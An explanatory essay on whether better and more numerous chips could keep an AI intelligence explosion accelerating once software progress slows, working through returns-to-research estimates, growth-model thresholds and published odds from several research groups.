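# Whether hardware feedback can sustain an intelligence explosion after software returns diminish

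## What the question asks: software, chips and effective compute

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of improving AI and each generation does that work better than the last, so progress becomes very fast. Most writing on the subject is about software, where AI finds better algorithms that produce better AI on existing chips. But software improvements may get harder to find. If they do, the outcome depends largely on whether AI can also improve chips and produce more of them, and on whether those gains would keep progress accelerating or only make it slow down more gradually.

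The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out Good's implicit step that the process repeats, with each AI building a successor that is better than it at building AI.

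"Unquestionably" is too strong. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 1% better than the second, and so on, the improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than 12% better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economic growth theory to argue that even fully automated research can fizzle out if ideas get harder to find fast enough or a necessary input runs short. "Designing a better machine" also covers several different kinds of work.

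### Three feedback loops

Much of the debate uses the three feedback loops described in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data, which gives better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that engineers now do at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). Each chip then performs more computation, which gives AI more to draw on. In the chip production loop, AI and robots produce more chips by building more factories, and they do all the work from mining the raw materials to running the finished plants. The chip technology and chip production loops together make up the hardware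 loop.

AI companies' computing capacity already grows both because they add chips and because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that the electric power available to Anthropic and OpenAI will grow about 2.5 to 3 times in 2026, while their computing capacity grows about 4 times. Power roughly tracks how much equipment a company runs, so most of that growth comes from more chips. The remaining factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

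Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies have ready access to data on their own workflows. Chip research is more varied, relies on know-how that specialists pass on in person, and needs physical experiments. Automating chip production also requires capable robots. The software feedback loop is also faster, since training a new model takes months and building a factory takes years. Because software is expected to come first, the question is whether hardware feedback can sustain an intelligence explosion after software returns diminish.

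### Effective compute

Comparing a better algorithm with a new factory requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes one, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same level of ability as the old one with a tenth of the computation, a company that adopts it has ten times as much effective compute on the same chips.

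An algorithm that is ten times as efficient, run on ten times as many chips, gives a hundredfold increase in effective compute. Researchers usually count such increases in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten, so this example comes to 2 OOMs. OOMs from different sources add, so 3 from software, 1 from better chips and 1 from more chips make 5 OOMs, or a factor of 100,000.

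*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the efficiency gain from each software innovation vary with the amount of computation, and finds that for some innovations it varies a lot. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at a small training scale, and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore come from having more chips. If so, software and hardware are less separable than multiplying them together implies, and a software slowdown on a fixed stock of chips might partly reverse once the stock grows.

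Effective compute also measures how much research labor AI can supply, and that labor can in turn increase effective compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computation to run than today's systems. Doubling the number of chips or halving the computation each task needs would double that workforce.

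### Returns to research

More researchers produce better technology, which supplies more researchers. Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The input is cumulative because technology builds on all past research effort. Two hundred people working for a year add twice as much input as 100 people.

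Their worked example starts with 200 units of input that produce 20 units of output. A tenth of the output, 2 units, goes back in as new input, so input grows by 1 percent per period. The table extends the example through two doublings of input, with a tenth of output reinvested throughout.

| r | Output at 200 units of input | Output at 400 | Output at 800 | Growth of input at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
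| 0.5 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 1% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 4% |

When r is 1, output doubles once for each doubling of input. The doubled output has twice as much input to expand, so growth stays at 1 percent. When r is 2, output doubles twice, and growth reaches 4 percent. When r is 0.5, output less than doubles, so the system still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Tadepalli (2026) describes the same threshold in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. When r is above 1, a doubling of research yields more than the next doubling requires, and when r is below 1, it yields less.

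Accelerating progress means that each equal step in capability, such as a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, takes less time than the one before. Human population has grown this way. Davidson and his coauthors note that it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people meant more farmers, but also more people to think of better ways to farm.

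What pulls r down is that ideas get harder to find. AI researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data once, and they can correct a bad balance between model size and data once. Economists write the strength of this effect as β. In the standard model, which Chan and colleagues use, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A. The proportional growth rate is then A^(λ−β), up to a constant, which rises over time only if λ exceeds β. That is the same condition as r above 1, because r equals λ/β. With no loss from researchers working in parallel, λ is 1 and r is simply 1/β. A β of 2 means that doubling the technology takes four times the cumulative research, so r is 0.5. With a β of one half, it takes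 only about 1.4 times, and r is 2.

So progress can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find from the start, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models like this one assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. This is hard to believe for a jump from thousands of researchers to millions, the scale that matters here, because some problems can't be solved until others have been.

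Taken literally, a constant r above 1 also leads to infinite output at a finite date. Modelers call this explosive growth, and the date a singularity. Ord recounts an early version, a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes half a year, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Chip progress has needed ever more labor and capital, new chips take time to make, and there are physical limits. Such a model can describe only a period, possibly a long one, before r falls below 1 and growth slows.

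### Two ways for software to slow down

Estimates of r for software are close to the threshold. The published central estimates that Tadepalli collects range from about 0.8 to 1.9, and Tadepalli's own estimate for the efficiency of running AI is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A software loop could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, or never accelerate. But "software returns diminish" can describe two situations, and sustaining an intelligence explosion through hardware feedback is much harder in one of them.

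Software progress may slow well before it reaches its limits. In that case, AI still finds better algorithms, but r has dropped below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a burst of software progress slows after about 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Forethought roughly estimates that training efficiency could improve by about 12 OOMs in total, so on those numbers three-quarters of the possible improvement would remain when progress slowed.

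Or software may near a limit, because training or running a system of a given ability presumably requires some minimum amount of computation. As algorithms approach that minimum, further research yields almost no improvement. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 for this kind of reason, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The difference matters because of how the loops combine. Effective compute is a product, so doublings from software and doublings from hardware add up, and Davidson and his coauthors accordingly add the r values of the loops. Suppose software has slowed to an r of 0.7 with room to spare. Hardware with an r of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate again even though neither loop could manage it alone. Now suppose software has hit its ceiling and contributes roughly zero. The same hardware leaves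 the total at 0.4, and only hardware with an r above 1 of its own would do. (Davidson and his coauthors think chips clear that bar.)

### Three outcomes for hardware

If the combined r is above 1, hardware restores acceleration, though progress may first fall below the speed software had reached. Forethought describes a path on which software advances quickly and then slows, and the hardware loop starts rather slowly and only later becomes extremely fast. Someone living through the slow period could easily mistake it for the end of the explosion.

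If the combined r is exactly 1, hardware keeps growth steady. That would be a coincidence, and any value slightly above or below 1 eventually makes growth speed up or slow down. But when r is close to 1, the change is gradual enough that growth is roughly steady in practice. The growth rate is proportional to cumulative input raised to the power r − 1, so with a combined r of 0.9, input must double ten times, a thousandfold increase, for the growth rate to halve.

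With a combined r well below 1, hardware only slows the decline in the growth rate. At r = 0.5, the same ten doublings cut that rate to about a thirtieth. AI would keep improving, and the total gain could still be very large, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

All of this applies once AI does most of the research. The rule that r must exceed 1 assumes that more output automatically becomes more research input, which is not true while research still has to wait for people. Whatever the value of r, handing research to millions of fast AI workers could make progress much faster at first. The value of r determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

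Software research is partway to sustaining its own acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining software loop would require each one-point gain on a broad index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

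## The view that better and more numerous chips keep progress accelerating

Davidson and colleagues think that if the software loop stops accelerating, hardware would probably make progress accelerate again. Software has a head start and shorter delays, but its returns are uncertain. They consider values of r from 0.5 to 2 reasonable, which includes values on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. Past research on chips has had much higher returns, and hardware still has plenty of room to grow. On Forethought's figures, the two hardware loops together could add nearly as many orders of magnitude as software if industry stays on Earth, and considerably more than software if industry captures the sun's energy in space.

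Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, takes a similar view in its article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. He expects diminishing returns to end the software loop fairly quickly, but he thinks growth driven by robots and chip factories could keep accelerating until it reaches physical limits. He also thinks the evidence for a chip feedback loop is stronger than the evidence for a software one.

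Davidson and his coauthors call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Most of the case depends on a few linked estimates about chip technology.

### The estimate for chip technology

Davidson and colleagues measure chip technology by how much computation a dollar buys, which improves when chips use less energy or cost less to make or run. They start from an earlier report by Davidson, which suggests that r for chips has recently been about 5, counting all the inputs to hardware research. This means that each time cumulative research doubled, computation per dollar doubled about five times, roughly a 32-fold gain.

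80,000 Hours gets half that value. Todd uses a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts β for semiconductors at 0.4, which makes r equal to 1/0.4, or 2.5. Doubling research then gives a gain of 5.6 times. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from what they measure. The β of 0.4 is for the industry's productivity, meaning how much it produces from its labor, equipment and materials combined. Research effort has grown 18-fold since 1971, and the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold by 2011. Measured by transistor counts, that is roughly 20 doublings of output for 4.2 of research, or an r of 4.8. Neither productivity nor transistor count measures computation per dollar. Todd also credits part of the gain in computing power to economies of scale, and whatever came from building more chips shouldn't count as a return to research.

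The next step allows for the fact that AI would replace the people in chip research but not the equipment. Davidson and his coauthors assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, and this brings r down from 5 to 3. Multiplying by 0.6 makes sense if

research input = thinking^0.6 × equipment^0.4

Doubling only the thinking then raises research input by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. With an r of 5, that multiplies computation per dollar by 8, which is three doublings.

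Thinking's exact share matters less than the shape of the formula, since the share would have to fall to 20 percent before r dropped to 1. The formula assumes that thinking can replace equipment just as well however lopsided the mix becomes. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, the measure of how easily one input can replace another, of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, extra thinking counts for less as thinking becomes plentiful. By the time AI has multiplied the thinking by six on the same equipment, thinking's effective share is down to 20 percent and r is down to 1. Millions of AI researchers sharing today's laboratories would pass that point almost at once. Chip companies would buy more equipment, but they would have to wait for it.

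Better chips help AI research in two ways, because the same budget can run more AI workers and train a more capable model. Davidson has estimated that doubling the size of a training run multiplies the model's output per unit of computation by two to four. The research note uses the low end of that range. Doubling chip technology then provides twice as much computation for running models and twice the output from each unit, which quadruples total output. Each doubling of chip technology therefore counts as two doublings of research labor, which raises r from 3 to 6.

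Figures reported by 80,000 Hours offer a crude check on this step, which is the most generous in the chain. Leading AI companies' computing power has been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and their revenue by a factor of 4 to 5. If revenue tracks useful output, output has doubled 1 to 1.5 times for each doubling of computing power, fewer than the two doublings this step assumes. Better software must account for some of that growth, so the effect of computing power is smaller still. But competition pushes prices down, so revenue may understate how much more useful the models have become.

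Finally, Davidson and colleagues lower r to about 4 because the easy gains are running out. A constant r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so this reduction accounts for r itself falling over time. They lower r further, by an unspecified amount, in deference to some experts who argue that the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. Both reductions are guesses, but they still think r is likely to be "comfortably above 1".

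The table applies the same steps to both starting points, including a one-third reduction for the loss of easy gains. The last row leaves out the doubling for more capable models.

| Step | Starting from 5 | Starting from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs to chip research | 5 | 2.5 |
| Thinking only, at 60 percent of inputs | 3 | 1.5 |
| More capable models (times two) | 6 | 3 |
| Fewer easy gains (minus a third) | 4 | 2 |
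| Fewer easy gains, no credit for more capable models | 2 | 1 |

Even with the lower starting point, r is 2. It falls to the threshold of 1 only if we also leave out the gains from more capable models, and any further reduction for the limits of current chipmaking would then put it below 1. So the claim that chip research has an r above 1 looks fairly robust, and more robust than the same claim about software. But r may be much closer to 1 than an estimate of 4 suggests, and all of these figures depend on equipment keeping up.

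Ord raises a more basic difficulty with estimates of this kind. Whether growth heads toward infinity depends on returns along the entire path, so measuring them over a limited stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He would still treat high measured returns as some evidence. He would also want to know how the returns are changing, and how far the time it takes to go around the loop can shrink. (For some hardware, such as a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, he puts that time in decades.)

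This weakens the case for hardware only somewhat, because that case doesn't depend on growth reaching infinity. But it means that past returns are weak evidence of how long the acceleration would last. Ord also warns that when a loop is close to its threshold, rough measurements can't show which side it is on. This is a bigger problem for software than for chips, because the estimated r of 4 for chips could be twice the true value and the conclusion would still hold.

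A reader's comment on Forethought's essay pointed out that improvements to the machines that print circuits often require new factories, whereas the essay treats chip technology as cognitive work with a cycle of months. Forethought agreed. Part of the chip technology loop therefore moves only as fast as construction, because AI can't benefit from those improvements until the factories are built.

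The same reader noted that the cost of chips currently limits AI companies more than energy does, so cheaper manufacturing would help even if chips used as much energy per operation as before. The authors accepted this too. It favors their case because it means chip research can make progress without improving energy efficiency.

### Robots that build robots

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues assume robots that can fully automate the building of chip factories. They argue that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, so r is 1 and growth is steady. If having more robots also improves robot technology at all, output more than doubles and r is above 1. Some improvement seems likely, because more robots can build more chips, which can run more AI researchers to improve the robots.

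Economists widely accept that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much. 80,000 Hours explains that this doesn't produce very fast growth today because people can reinvest output in factories but not in additional workers, and the same workforce in a factory twice the size doesn't make twice as much. Robots would remove that constraint. Todd cites a calculation by Epoch AI researchers in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 each raise growth to 30 percent a year in a standard economic model. That rate is extremely fast but constant, and it keeps rising only if the growing population of machines also produces more innovation.

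The economists Trammell and Korinek review what growth theory implies about AI that can do essentially all work, and they find strong support for the first part of this argument. Automating production so that machines can copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. This fits the view of Davidson and his coauthors, who are more confident in chip production than in chip technology. However, growth could reach a higher rate and stay there without continuing to accelerate.

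If scarce raw materials take more and more work to extract, doubling the number of robots will less than double output. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They accept that this must end once industry has used up the materials on Earth or in the solar system, but they see a lot of room for acceleration before then.

Their reply requires innovation to offset scarcity before it can raise r above 1. Suppose scarcity means that twice as many robots produce only 1.9 times as much. Better technology then has to increase output by about 5 percent per doubling just to bring r back to 1. That is a modest gain, but the historical record comes from an economy that grew by a few percent a year, in which engineers had decades to find substitutes. At 30 percent a year, the economy would double in less than three years, and engineers would have to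 find substitutes much sooner, though far more researchers would be looking for them.

Energy may be a tighter constraint than ore. AI data centers use about 1 percent of electricity, according to 80,000 Hours, and if their use doubled every year, it would exceed today's entire supply after seven years. The eventual limit is much higher. Todd cites Forethought's illustration that 5 percent of solar energy could run 100 trillion robots about as efficient as the human body. This illustrates how large the robot population could become, but not how quickly anyone could build the solar panels.

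Because energy has to grow along with chips, the reader who commented on Forethought's essay expected this loop to involve AI labor enlarging the whole economy, not only automating chipmaking. (The reader still expected deliberate automation of chip production to account for most of the acceleration.) The authors agreed with this as well.

Doubling the inputs doubles the output only if every input doubles, so robots that can run a chip plant but can't build a power station or open a mine are not enough to double output. If some essential tasks still need people, the supply of people doesn't double with everything else, and r can fall below 1.

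Todd thinks most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that sufficiently autonomous robots won't be possible, not that growth would stay normal if they were. Making enough robots may be easier than making them autonomous enough. He estimates that the world's car factories, if converted, could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year.

### Growth that pays for more chips

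Chip production can also grow before robots can do everything, as long as AI earns enough to pay for it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run, does the work of a human knowledge worker, and could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. At those rates, companies would invest trillions of dollars in making more chips. Doubling computing power doubles the number of AI workers and also makes each one better, so revenue more than doubles. Companies then spend that revenue on more computing power.

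Todd adds that each doubling of investment in chips has increased computing power about fivefold, which would make this loop very strong. But that figure comes from decades of research, so it isn't the return to expect from next year's spending. A company that doubles its chip budget today gets roughly twice as many chips. The larger gain comes only if the extra money also funds research, and only after that research produces a better chip.

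Todd acknowledges forces that work against the loop. Chip production gets harder to expand as it grows, competition between AI companies can lower prices, and each additional AI worker may be worth less than the last. He thinks falling prices and diminishing usefulness have not cancelled the gains in recent history. Without robots, though, he expects them to outweigh the gains eventually, because once everyone has a hundred AI experts checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it cost to make.

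Todd illustrates the hardware-led path with Epoch AI's GATE model, in which companies reinvest in computer hardware to automate more and more work. On the default settings, the world economy doubles within five years, by which time it is growing 20 percent a year. After 15 years it is 30 times its original size and growing 50 percent a year. Todd associates this slower, hardware-led view with takeoffs of 5 to 20 years, and the software-led view with an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months.

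### Adding the loops together

In Davidson and colleagues' sum, software that has slowed still contributes its own r, so hardware doesn't have to sustain acceleration alone. If software's r has fallen to 0.6, doubling cumulative research makes software only about 1.5 times as efficient, and progress slows if software is on its own. Hardware needs to contribute only 0.4 to bring the total to 1. With the more cautious starting point, chip technology has an r of 2, so the same doubling of research makes chips 4 times as good. The combined r is then 2.6, and AI research labor grows about sixfold. If robots also double the number of chips, with no improvement in robot technology, the total is 3.6 and labor grows about twelvefold.

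The sum is less reliable as a guide to the first years after software slows. It applies when cumulative input doubles in every field at the same time, but large companies have already put decades of work into chip research, so AI may need a long time to double that total. Better chips also take longer to reach AI companies than better algorithms do. For a while, progress could depend mostly on software, whose r is 0.6, and slow down even though the combined r is well above 1.

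The March 2025 note explained this without the underlying mathematics, which it described as forthcoming. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the mathematics for a network of research fields that feed into one another. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

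### How likely acceleration is

Davidson and colleagues give very rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work in each loop.

| Loops involved | Odds of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

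If software alone can't sustain acceleration, these odds imply about a 50 percent chance that better chips make up the difference and about an 80 percent chance that better and more numerous chips do. Software alone falls short in 50 percent of cases. Adding better chips lowers that to 25 percent, and adding more chips as well lowers it to 10 percent.

Considered on its own, chip technology has a 65 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, but that falls to no more than 50 percent once we know that software has failed to do so. The odds fall because the r values are correlated, for which Davidson and his coauthors give two reasons. If extra computation doesn't make AI much more intelligent, both hardware loops are weaker. If extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, perhaps because experiments and other non-cognitive work already limit its speed, all three loops are weaker. They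 conclude that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more likely than if the loops were independent.

So it matters why software slowed. If millions of AI researchers had plenty of ideas but couldn't test them fast enough, chip research could well run into the same problem, since it requires physical experiments. If algorithms had come close to their limit, that would be little reason to doubt that chip research could progress, but further acceleration would have to come almost entirely from hardware.

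The odds are for what is technically possible, and leave out human decisions to slow progress. Davidson and his coauthors say the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower once one includes regulation and cultural constraints. Hardware seems more exposed to such constraints than software. A software explosion could take place inside one company's data centers. Forethought expects an explosion that also needs better chips to involve several of the places where the semiconductor industry operates, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and any of their governments could obstruct it.

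Expanding chip production would involve even more of the world's industry. Forethought thinks this may favor countries such as China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and more permissive regulation. The odds also exclude the risk of war, which would have more time to break out during a slower explosion. 80,000 Hours suggests that a later takeoff, after a longer period of obvious upheaval, might come amid more intense conflict.

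## A growth model in which partial automation of chip research is enough

The odds for each loop assume that AI has fully automated the work in it. Fully automating chip research could take a long time, because much of the work happens in laboratories and factories. But hardware feedback might become self-sustaining well before then. Davidson and colleagues model research fields that feed into one another in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). On their central estimates, growth becomes explosive once AI performs 20 percent of the tasks in chip research, even if people still do everything else in the economy.

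### From one technology to the whole economy

Take chips on their own, and suppose AI can do a fraction f of the research tasks while people do the rest. The two kinds of work combine as

research input = people^(1−f) × AI labor^f

If f is 0.2, doubling the amount of AI labor multiplies research input by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 percent. That sounds feeble. But with an r of 5, a doubling of cumulative research doubles chip technology five times, so a fifth of a doubling is enough for one. Chips end up twice as good, the same budget then buys twice as much AI labor, and the loop has returned as much as went in. For a single technology, the condition for explosive growth is therefore

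f × r > 1

The rule that r must exceed 1 is the special case in which AI does everything.

Now add software. The amount of AI labor depends on how efficient the software is, how much computation a dollar buys, and how many dollars go into computing. A gain in either technology therefore supplies more AI labor for research on both. Better chips speed up software research, and better software puts more AI workers on chip research. As before, the contributions add up:

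f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H > 1

S stands for software and H for hardware, meaning chip technology. If AI does half of software research, where r is 1, and a tenth of chip research, where r is 5, each contributes 0.5 and the total is 1.

The last addition is money. AI can also produce ordinary goods and services, and the economy can spend part of the extra output on more chips. It can help with research on general technology too, which covers everything outside AI and chips that makes the economy more productive. The full condition is

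f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

f_Y is the share of tasks in ordinary production that AI performs, and f_A is its share of the tasks in general research. The symbol α is capital's share of national income, which leaves 1−α for labor. Each term gives the further increase in AI labor, in percent, that one channel eventually produces when AI labor rises by 1 percent. If the terms add up to more than 1, every increase leads to a larger one.

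The term for ordinary production is f_Y, even though labor is only part of what goes into production. A 1 percent increase in AI labor initially raises output by f_Y × (1−α) percent, where 1−α is the labor share. But some of that output is invested in buildings and machinery, which raise output again, and in the standard growth model this multiplies the original gain by 1/(1−α). The labor share cancels, leaving f_Y. Investment multiplies the gain from general technology by the same factor, but general technology makes both labor and capital more productive, so its initial gain is not reduced by the labor share, and the 1−α stays in the last term.

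Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, give a rule for more complicated versions, which is to multiply the percentage responses at every step of each loop and then add the results for all the loops. In the chip loop, a 1 percent rise in AI labor raises research input by f_H percent. This raises chip technology by r_H times that percentage, and AI labor rises by the same percentage as chip technology, so the product for this loop is f_H·r_H.

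### The thresholds

Davidson and his coauthors set r at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology, with a labor share of 0.6. Dividing 0.32 by 0.6 gives 0.53, so the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

| Where AI does part of the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
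| Every sector equally | 13% |

Hardware supplies 5 of the 7.53 points available if AI does everything. Extending automation from AI and chip research to the entire economy lowers the threshold only from 17 to 13 percent. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production. The condition gives a ratio of five. They may have meant the comparison with general research, where the ratio is roughly ten.

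Growth responds to automation weakly at first and then very strongly. If the terms add up to 0.5, a 1 percent increase in AI labor leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If they add up to 0.9, the total is 10 percent. With equal automation in every sector, a sum of 0.5 corresponds to automating about 7 percent of tasks, close to the 8 percent the column gives for doubling the economy's long-run growth rate. So an economy that had only doubled its growth rate would be most of the way to the explosion threshold.

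Some software research may already exceed these percentages. At Anthropic, AI's share was 26 percent in August 2026. If that figure approximated f_S across the industry, software would contribute 0.26, and AI would need to do about 15 percent of chip research to supply the rest. The figure is only a loose proxy, because work that AI completes under supervision still uses some human time, and a task counts as automated in the model only if more AI labor can substitute for people in doing it.

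The thresholds also assume that abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work. If human tasks become bottlenecks, AI has to keep taking over new tasks quickly enough to offset them.

This condition leaves out two adjustments from the 2025 research note by Davidson and colleagues. Counting only the thinking in chip research lowers r from 5 to 3, so AI would have to do a third of the thinking instead of a fifth. Allowing for more capable models then doubles r to 6, which lowers the required share to a sixth. The two adjustments nearly cancel, but the second is much less certain.

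Ord also notes that the model measures AI by its computational efficiency, not its intelligence. He therefore calls the result a labor explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### When software research has slowed

Suppose AI does all of the software research, but the r for software has fallen to 0.5. Software then contributes 0.5 to the sum, and chip research has to contribute the other 0.5. With an r of 5 for chip research, automating just 10 percent of it is enough.

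Suppose 10 percent of chip research is automated and AI labor doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. Software research also doubles ten times, and with an r of 0.5, software efficiency doubles five times, making it 32 times as high. Chip research increases by a factor of 1,024^0.1, which is one doubling, but with an r of 5, that also makes chips 32 times as good. Together, these improvements provide 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as much AI labor, which matches the initial increase. If more than 10 percent of chip research were automated, the resulting increase would be larger than the initial one.

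The result is quite sensitive to both values of r. The table shows how much of chip research AI has to do if it already does all of the software research but none of the other work.

| r for hardware | Software r of 0.7 | Software r of 0.5 | Software at its limit (r of 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| 3.3 | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 100% |

If the true r for hardware is 1, AI needs to do half of chip research, rather than 10 percent, when software's r has fallen to 0.5. A tenth of chip research might consist of writing code, running simulations and checking designs, but half would presumably include a good deal of work that depends on physical experiments or specialists' know-how. If software has reached its limit, an r of 1 for hardware requires complete automation just to reach the threshold.

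The paper's best-known result looks less secure if software progress slows. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues combine full automation of software research with 5 percent automation in the other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. With their central values, software contributes 1 and the other sectors together contribute about 0.33, for a total of 1.33, so most of the total depends on software not having slowed. If software's r is 0.5, the total falls to 0.83, below the threshold of 1, and growth would settle at a higher steady rate instead of exploding. Raising the total above 1 again would require about 8 percent automation in the other sectors.

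In the simulation, software is already at the threshold and the other sectors push it over, so the result doesn't show that a little hardware feedback can rescue software progress after it has slowed. The threshold condition supports that claim better, because it can be met even when software is well below the threshold, but this requires more automation of chip research or a high r for hardware.

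### Where the estimate for chips comes from

The r of 5 goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which is also the source of the β of 0.4 that 80,000 Hours uses for semiconductor productivity. The r of 5 is based on transistor counts, and the 2017 working-paper version shows the calculation. The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years from 1971, which is steady growth of 35 percent a year, while research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, and the inverse is an r of about 5.

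To measure research effort, Bloom and his coauthors added up the research and development budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. They divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Strictly, r depends on cumulative research rather than each year's effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate.

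One common objection turns out not to matter here. If researchers get in each other's way, λ is less than 1, and Bloom and colleagues check their results with a λ of 0.75. The estimate of β then falls in the same proportion, and r, which is λ/β, remains 35 divided by 6.8. (A low λ does affect how quickly a sudden expansion of research pays off.)

The choice of whose research to count does matter. Intel, for example, spends heavily on research that has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of its patents in 1970 and 8 percent by 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore try several ways of adding up the budgets. Nintil, a blog that rechecked their data, objects to grouping chip manufacturers with companies that have never led in transistor counts. It looks instead at TSMC and the equipment makers, whose research effort grew eightfold between 1995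 and 2015.

| Research counted | Growth of effort per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' baseline | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Budgets weighted by share of semiconductor patents | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broader count, less weight on conglomerates | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| TSMC and equipment makers, 1995–2015 (Nintil) | 10.5% | 3.3 |

The figure for Intel is probably too low, because the company was tiny in 1971 and counting from then exaggerates how much research the whole industry added. The figure for TSMC and its suppliers is harder to dismiss. Nintil concludes that its eightfold increase in research effort matches the lowest estimate from Bloom and colleagues, but their increase took 43 years and Nintil's took 20. Transistor counts doubled about ten times in those 20 years while research effort doubled three times, so r is about 3.3. With that value, AI would have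 to do 15 percent of chip research in the case above, instead of 10 percent.

All of these estimates assume that transistor counts keep growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge talk of a slowdown, adding that "there always seems to be such discussion". The assumption was cautious for their purpose, which was to show that ideas get harder to find, because any slowdown would only strengthen that conclusion. It is optimistic in the growth model, where r would be 2.9 if transistor growth fell to 20 percent a year while research effort kept growing by 6.8 percent. Nintil points out that transistor count is the most favorable measure of chip progress, and that other measures, such as how fast a processor runs a single task, have slowed more.

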